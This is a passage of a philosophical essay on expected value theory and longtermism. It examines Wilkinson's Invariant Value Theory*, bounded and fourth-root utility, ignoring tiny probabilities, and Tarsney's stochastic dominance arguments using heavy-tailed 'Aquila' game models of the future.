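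Under Invariant Value Theory*, mixing reverses the ranking of A and B. The mixture with A has g = 0.52 and h = 0.48, for a score of 0.040, while the mixture with B has g = 0.475 and h = 0.425, for a score of 0.045. Someone following the rule would plan to choose B if the choice turned out to matter, but would then want to switch to A when it did.

The reversal occurs because g² − h² equals (g − h) × (g + h), and g + h is the probability of survival. Survival therefore counts twice, once through its effect on g − h and again as a multiplier. Before mixing, B has only half of A's chance of survival. After mixing, B's chance is 90% and A's is 100%, so multiplying by g + h has little effect on the ranking. Ranking by g − h alone avoids the reversal because mixing shrinks both scores in the same proportion, A's from 0.20 to 0.04 and B's from 0.25 to 0.05.

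Given Independence, the appeal to symmetry also counts against Wilkinson's rule. We can split option A into an 80% chance of the symmetric Aquila game and a 20% chance of a good future. Option B is a 25% chance of the symmetric game, a 25% chance of a good future and a 50% chance of extinction. If the symmetric game is worth 0, Independence lets us replace it with a certain 0 in both options. A then offers a 20% chance of a good future and B offers a 25% chance of the same future, with nothing otherwise. So anyone who values the symmetric game at 0 and accepts Independence must choose B.

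Wilkinson acknowledges that the rule and Meacham's theory both violate Independence, but doesn't consider this fatal. The reply relies on another of Wilkinson's papers, *Flummoxing Expectations*, which argues from impossibility results that any decision theory satisfying Independence must violate at least one of several other very plausible conditions. On this view, violating Independence may even count in the rule's favour.

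There is some independent reason to think that unlimited values make principles of this kind harder to maintain. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue that people whose preferences give rise to the St Petersburg paradox already violate Countable Independence, a version of the principle for infinite mixtures. But the reversal between A and B is a more serious failure, because it needs a mixture of only two prospects.

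Goodsell's theory adds two symmetry principles to ordinary Independence. Shifting or stretching the value of every outcome leaves the ranking of prospects unchanged, and replacing every outcome with its negative reverses the ranking. Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent with Independence, with a complete ranking of all prospects, and with the rule that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones is always an improvement. With a further continuity axiom, which is also consistent with the rest, they imply Relative Expectation Theory and a value of ln 2 for the Pasadena game.

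Wilkinson's impossibility results must therefore depend on some condition beyond these, and the reply is no more convincing than that condition. Goodsell's approach also has a drawback, since the explicit rule of cutting at a shared absolute value doesn't rank every pair of prospects, and Goodsell's proof that it can be extended to a complete ranking doesn't construct one. But the explicit rule is enough for the choice between A and B, and the case for B seems stronger.

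### Unlimited priority for the far future

Both ways of making the cut matter for longtermism. They imply that if the Aquila game is skewed towards good futures, any increase in the chance of survival, or in the odds that the future is good, outranks any finite benefit in the present.

For example, suppose a surviving future has a 60% chance of being good, and an intervention raises the chance of survival from 50% to 50.0001%. Under Invariant Value Theory*, the intervention's advantage in the units used above is about 0.2 when ε is a millionth, 200,000 when ε is a trillionth, and 200 billion when ε is a billionth of a billionth. A present benefit of s never contributes more than s, so the intervention's advantage eventually exceeds it as ε shrinks, however large s is. Present benefits can therefore only break ties, whereas the usual case for longtermism multiplies large but finite numbers,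 so a big enough present benefit could still outweigh the intervention.

If the game is skewed towards bad futures, raising the chance of survival is worse than any finite loss, so no present benefit could compensate for it. The verdict on reducing extinction risk therefore depends entirely on whether the probability of a good future is above or below one half. Moving that probability from 49.9999% to 50.0001% would change a reduction in extinction risk from worse than any finite loss to better than any finite gain. Raising the probability of a good future is an improvement in either case.

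Wilkinson doesn't think this implication is specific to one theory. The other extensions that can compare such options share it, and the difference between two Skewed Aquila games resembles the St Petersburg game, which a risk-neutral theory must rank above any finite value. This makes the dispute between A and B more important, because each rule gives its preferred option an unlimited advantage, so no difference in present benefits could make up for choosing the wrong rule.

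Wilkinson embraced this conclusion in the 2022 working paper, arguing that Invariant Value Theory* rescues longtermism in a much stronger form. Wilkinson ended the paper by calling improvements to the long-term future "vastly, overwhelmingly more valuable" than anything else we might accomplish.

The 2026 paper calls the implication "perhaps surprising and counterintuitive" and the result "only suggestive". Wilkinson now allows that the correct model of the future might have an ordinary expected value, in which case present benefits could compete again. Wilkinson thinks it more plausible, though, that the range of reasonable models produces distributions so badly behaved that even Invariant Value Theory* can't compare them.

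## Replacing or restricting expected value theory

If realistic models of the future defeat Invariant Value Theory*, Wilkinson accepts that there may again be a compelling argument for giving up risk neutrality. Some philosophers would give it up anyway, because they object to letting tiny probabilities of vast outcomes decide what is best. Their theories either reduce the influence of extreme outcomes or limit which choices expected value theory applies to.

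### Utility that grows more slowly than value

Expected utility theory converts the value of each outcome into a utility and ranks prospects by their expected utility. A better outcome always has a higher utility, but utility need not rise in proportion to value. If utility flattens out for very good and very bad outcomes, the tails of the Aquila game matter less. Someone who follows the theory then avoids risks among large gains and seeks them among large losses.

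Let u be the fourth root of |v|, with the sign of v kept, so that a value of 10,000 has utility 10 and a value of −10,000 has utility −10. Gains beyond a large value M then contribute about

∫ from M to ∞ of v^(1/4) × a·v^(−3/2) dv = 4a / M^(1/4)

to the expected utility. This shrinks to zero as M grows, so the gains add up to a finite amount. So do the losses, and the symmetric Aquila game has an expected utility of 0.

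Wilkinson used this fourth root in 2022. The published version appears to use a square root, which isn't enough because the integrand becomes a/v, and the integral then grows without limit, by 4.6a for every hundredfold increase in M. Any power below one half would work.

With the fourth root, the theory can compare the options in all five test cases. It also ranks option B, which has better odds of a good future, above option A, which guarantees survival, because both expected utilities are proportional to g − h. Unlike Invariant Value Theory*, it satisfies Independence.

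The far future also loses its unlimited priority. If we set b to 1, so that the density falls to half its peak at v = 1, a future that is certain to be good has an expected utility of √3. This is the same as the utility of a guaranteed value of 9, even though the future's expected value is infinite. With a power of 0.49 instead of 0.25, the equivalent guaranteed value is about 2,000, and it grows without limit as the power approaches one half. The importance of the far future therefore depends on the exact curve, and the need to avoid undefined expectations doesn't determine which curve to use.

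Some games still have no expected utility when utility is the fourth root of the payoff. One is the Pasadena game with the size of each payoff raised to the fourth power and its sign kept, so that the first four payoffs are 16, −16, about 51 and −256. Their utilities are the original Pasadena payoffs, so the game has no expected utility. A similar game can be built for any utility function that is unbounded both above and below. If the function is unbounded only above, a version of the St Petersburg game has infinite expected utility, and the theory can't compare two such games properly. Wilkinson is right that, for any given pair of options, some utility function can handle them, but someone who has to choose one function in advance needs it to be bounded.

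Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which weights outcomes according to an agent's attitude to risk, could achieve something similar. But it would have to treat gains and losses separately, which Wilkinson expects its supporters to find ad hoc.

### Objections to choosing an attitude to risk

Wilkinson has three objections to adopting a risk attitude to solve this problem. The attitude would have no independent justification, since it would be imposed on agents regardless of how they feel about risk. Adopting it would also reverse the usual method, in which we settle our attitude to risk in simple cases and then apply it to complicated ones. In 2022 Wilkinson added the related worry that the correct theory of what is better would depend on which prospects the world happens to contain.

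These objections are convincing against the fourth root, which has little else to recommend it. They are weaker against bounded utility, because someone might already accept a bound after thinking about the St Petersburg game.

The third objection is that there are strong arguments for risk neutrality, including Harsanyi's theorem. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that each choice belongs to a series of decisions, and that anyone without an extreme aversion to risk would want us to maximise expected value throughout the series. This is a good reason to be risk-neutral about ordinary gambles, but a weaker one where expected values don't exist. Repeating the Aquila game only makes the average payoff more spread out.

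### What a bound costs

A bounded utility function stays between two fixed levels, so every prospect has a finite expected utility. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of risky prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory implies that we should give up any sure good for a tiny chance of something good enough. A timid theory implies that we should pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. A non-transitive theory allows X to be better than Y, and Y better than Z, without X being better than Z.

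Suppose we start with a guaranteed benefit and repeatedly trade it for one ten times as large, each time multiplying the chance of getting it by 0.999. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 trades the chance of getting the benefit is about 2 in 10^22. We have to accept the final gamble, refuse one of the trades, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

A theory with bounded utility can prefer a guaranteed 1,000 to a 99.9% chance of a trillion. Suppose that u = v/(1 + |v|), which stays between −1 and 1. The guaranteed 1,000 has a utility just above 0.999, while a 99.9% chance of any larger amount, with 0 otherwise, has an expected utility below 0.999.

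The same function gives a worse result for losses. To avoid a certain loss of 1,000, someone following it would take a 99.9% chance of a disaster, however terrible, in return for a 0.1% chance of losing nothing. This is hard to accept in a theory meant to handle futures of immense misery.

Longtermism can still hold if utility levels off slowly enough. Suppose value is measured in lives and u = v/(U + |v|), where U is a large number. A good future with value much larger than U has a utility close to 1, so if a surviving future is sure to be that good, lowering extinction risk by 10^-8 adds about 10^-8 to expected utility. Saving a million people today adds at most 10^6/U. Reducing extinction risk is therefore better whenever U is above 10^14, but saving lives now may be better if U is much lower. If a surviving future might instead be equally bad, the benefit of reducing extinction risk is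 multiplied by the probability of a good future minus the probability of a bad one.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another response is to ignore possibilities that are improbable enough. In the eighteenth century, Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, and Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended modern versions. Kosonen discusses the idea in *Expected Value Fanaticism* as an alternative to fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, a tiny chance of something good enough can be better.

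Ignoring very small probabilities addresses the weakest part of Wilkinson's argument, its reliance on any positive probability of unlimited growth. Someone who ignores chances below one in a billion can ignore the whole cluster model if they think the physics it requires has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right.

A rule that ignores very improbable outcomes can't apply to outcomes one at a time, because every exact value in the Aquila game has probability zero, and any future becomes extremely improbable if we describe it in enough detail. A better version ignores the most extreme outcomes at each end, up to a total probability of ε, so that every comparison involves finite numbers. This resembles Invariant Value Theory*, except that ε stays fixed instead of shrinking to zero.

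However, the choice of ε determines how much the far future matters. For example, the earlier intervention that raises the chance of survival from 50% to 50.0001% has an advantage of about 2 × 10^-7 divided by ε, in the units used before.

| Chances ignored at each end | Advantage of the intervention |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2 |
| 1 in a billion | 200 |
| 1 in a trillion | 200,000 |

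A present benefit of 100 is better than the intervention in the first two rows and worse in the last two, so the choice of cut-off determines which option is better. The main objection to ignoring small probabilities is that any cut-off is arbitrary. There is no obvious reason to draw the line at a billion rather than a million.

Small risks also add up. If 100,000 people each ignore a separate 1-in-20,000 chance of causing a death, the probability that at least one person dies is over 99%. The rule can also rank two options as equally good when one adds a one-in-a-billion chance of universal misery with no compensating benefit. With ε fixed at one in a thousand, mixing options A and B with the symmetric Aquila game still reverses their ranking, so this version also violates Independence.

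Even without undefined expectations, the case for longtermism may depend on which probabilities we treat as small enough to ignore. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) compares long-term and near-term interventions using two models. In one, humanity settles space and the potential value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. In the other, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. The case for longtermism looks robust if we maximise expected value, but on some plausible empirical views it relies heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On those views, ignoring probabilities below a high enough threshold would remove much of the case.

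### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Almost every theory of risk in the literature implies that we should reject a dominated option. Choosing one is difficult to justify, because the alternative is at least as likely to reach any level of value we care about. The principle doesn't rely on expected values, so it also applies to the Aquila game.

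Dominance settles the first three test cases. In No Change, the options have identical distributions, so neither can be better. In Improving the Present, saving a life raises the probability of reaching every level of value. In Improving the Future, the campaign makes good futures more likely and bad ones less likely.

In Reducing Extinction Risk, neither option dominates the other. Suppose an intervention raises the chance of survival from 50% to 60%, and a surviving future has a 60% chance of being good. The probability of a good future rises from 30% to 36%, but the probability of a bad one also rises, from 20% to 24%. Wilkinson says in a footnote that failing to rank such options would violate a weak form of dominance, but this seems to be a mistake, since the intervention lowers the probability of an outcome above any given very bad level. For the same reason, neither of options A and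 B dominates the other.

Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that dominance requires much more of us once we include uncertainty about value that our choice doesn't affect. Consider a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. It is more likely than doing nothing to produce a gain, but also more likely to produce a loss, so neither option dominates.

The world's total value also includes the unknown value of everything else in the universe, measured here in lives. For any total x, the gamble lifts the world to at least x if it saves two lives and everything else falls short of x by no more than two. It drops the world below x if it causes a death and everything else exceeds x by less than one. The first range is twice as wide as the second. So as long as the probability density of the background value changes by less than a factor of two over any distance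 of three lives, the gamble raises the probability of reaching every total, and therefore dominates doing nothing.

Tarsney shows that even modest background uncertainty brings dominance close to expected value theory. In one example, the background value has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero, and its tails shrink exponentially. A gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving some number of lives.

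| Lives the gamble may save | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 25% | above about 25.2% |
| 2,000 | above 0.025% | above about 0.3% |

The two theories nearly agree about ordinary gambles, but dominance is far less demanding about long shots. Tarsney regards this as an advantage, because people would often be free to turn down tiny chances of enormous payoffs. *Expected Value, to a Point* (Tarsney 2025) develops the argument further.

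The result doesn't require the background to have an expected value. Tarsney also uses a background with Agnesi-like tails, and a wide enough Aquila game would also work, since its density changes slowly. So even if Wilkinson is right about the future, dominance can still guide many ordinary choices about the present. Tarsney's background may have no expected value, because one suggested distribution for the size of the universe has tails with a power of −5/3, between those of the Aquila and Agnesi games.

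But Tarsney assumes that each option has finitely many possible payoffs and that the background is independent of the choice. Reducing extinction risk breaks these assumptions, because it changes the chance that the vast future exists. Adding a separate background doesn't help if its tails also follow a power law. For outcomes far enough below zero, the extra bad futures raise the chance of disaster by more than the extra good ones lower it, because good futures lower it only when the background is already terrible.

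### How much longtermism dominance supports

Tarsney also compares saving one life for certain with a small chance of enabling an astronomical number of good lives. If uncertainty about the universe's value spans at least a billion lives, dominance requires taking the small chance when it is well above about one in a billion. When the chance is 10^-30, people may choose either option. This example leaves out the possibility that survival leads to an immensely bad future. If that possibility is included with Aquila tails, dominance never requires or forbids reducing extinction risk.

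Improving the quality of the future does better, even if it causes some harm in the present. Suppose that survival is certain, the future has a 60% chance of being good, and the density of the Aquila game falls to half its peak at a trillion lives. If a campaign means losing 1,000 present lives, it dominates doing nothing once it raises the chance of a good future by more than about 2.5 in 10 billion. Dominance therefore supports a form of longtermism that focuses on making the future good, without special concern for whether humanity survives.

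Strangely, this approach lets our choices depend on uncertainty about galaxies we can never affect. Tarsney replies with the case of Methuselah, who is alone in the universe and must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a random device will then add or remove an unknown number of years, typically thousands, the gamble gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any given total. Tarsney argues that value elsewhere in the universe plays the same role as the device for someone who cares about total value.

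This reply is persuasive, but dominance still leaves many choices open. Without enough background uncertainty, it doesn't even require choosing a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives over a 51% chance of saving ten. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, rejects dominance as a complete replacement for expected value but keeps it as a backup where expected values fail. That seems a better role for it, since it gives the first three verdicts without any of the disputed rules for adding up the tails.

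### Considering only the future we can model

Another proposal keeps expected value theory but applies it only to effects we have some basis for predicting. We often have useful evidence about medicine or accidents over the next few decades, but by definition we have almost none about particular events after Wilkinson's time t. The forecasting record gives this view some support. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts with horizons longer than a century, and in existing data, accuracy falls as the horizon grows.

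Vaden Masrani had already claimed, in the 2020 essay *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, that expectations over the future are undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. Elliott Thornley and Owen Cotton-Barratt both replied to the essay. The argument has a gap, since an expectation can be defined even when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads might need any number of tosses, but the expected number is two.

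Wilkinson's argument depends instead on heavy tails. Masrani's reasoning would also apply to next week, which could unfold in infinitely many ways, so it would threaten the short-term calculations this proposal is meant to keep. Wilkinson's argument doesn't threaten those calculations if we count only value before a fixed date and that value has an upper limit.

The proposal works well when our choice doesn't change the prospects for the distant future. In Improving the Present, leaving out everything after t gives the right answer, because both options have the same distribution after t. But an extinction next year would remove every life after t, and we can know that without predicting any particular event in the distant future. If we ignore those lives, we have to give up Impartiality in practice or assume that the good and bad possibilities cancel out.

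The choice of date then greatly affects the result. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, lowering extinction risk by 10^-8 saves about 80 lives in expectation. If we also count everyone born over the next thousand years, at about 130 million births a year, the figure is around 1,400, compared with a million on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate. Preventing extinction could still be worthwhile at these lower figures, but it would have to compete on cost with other ways of saving lives.
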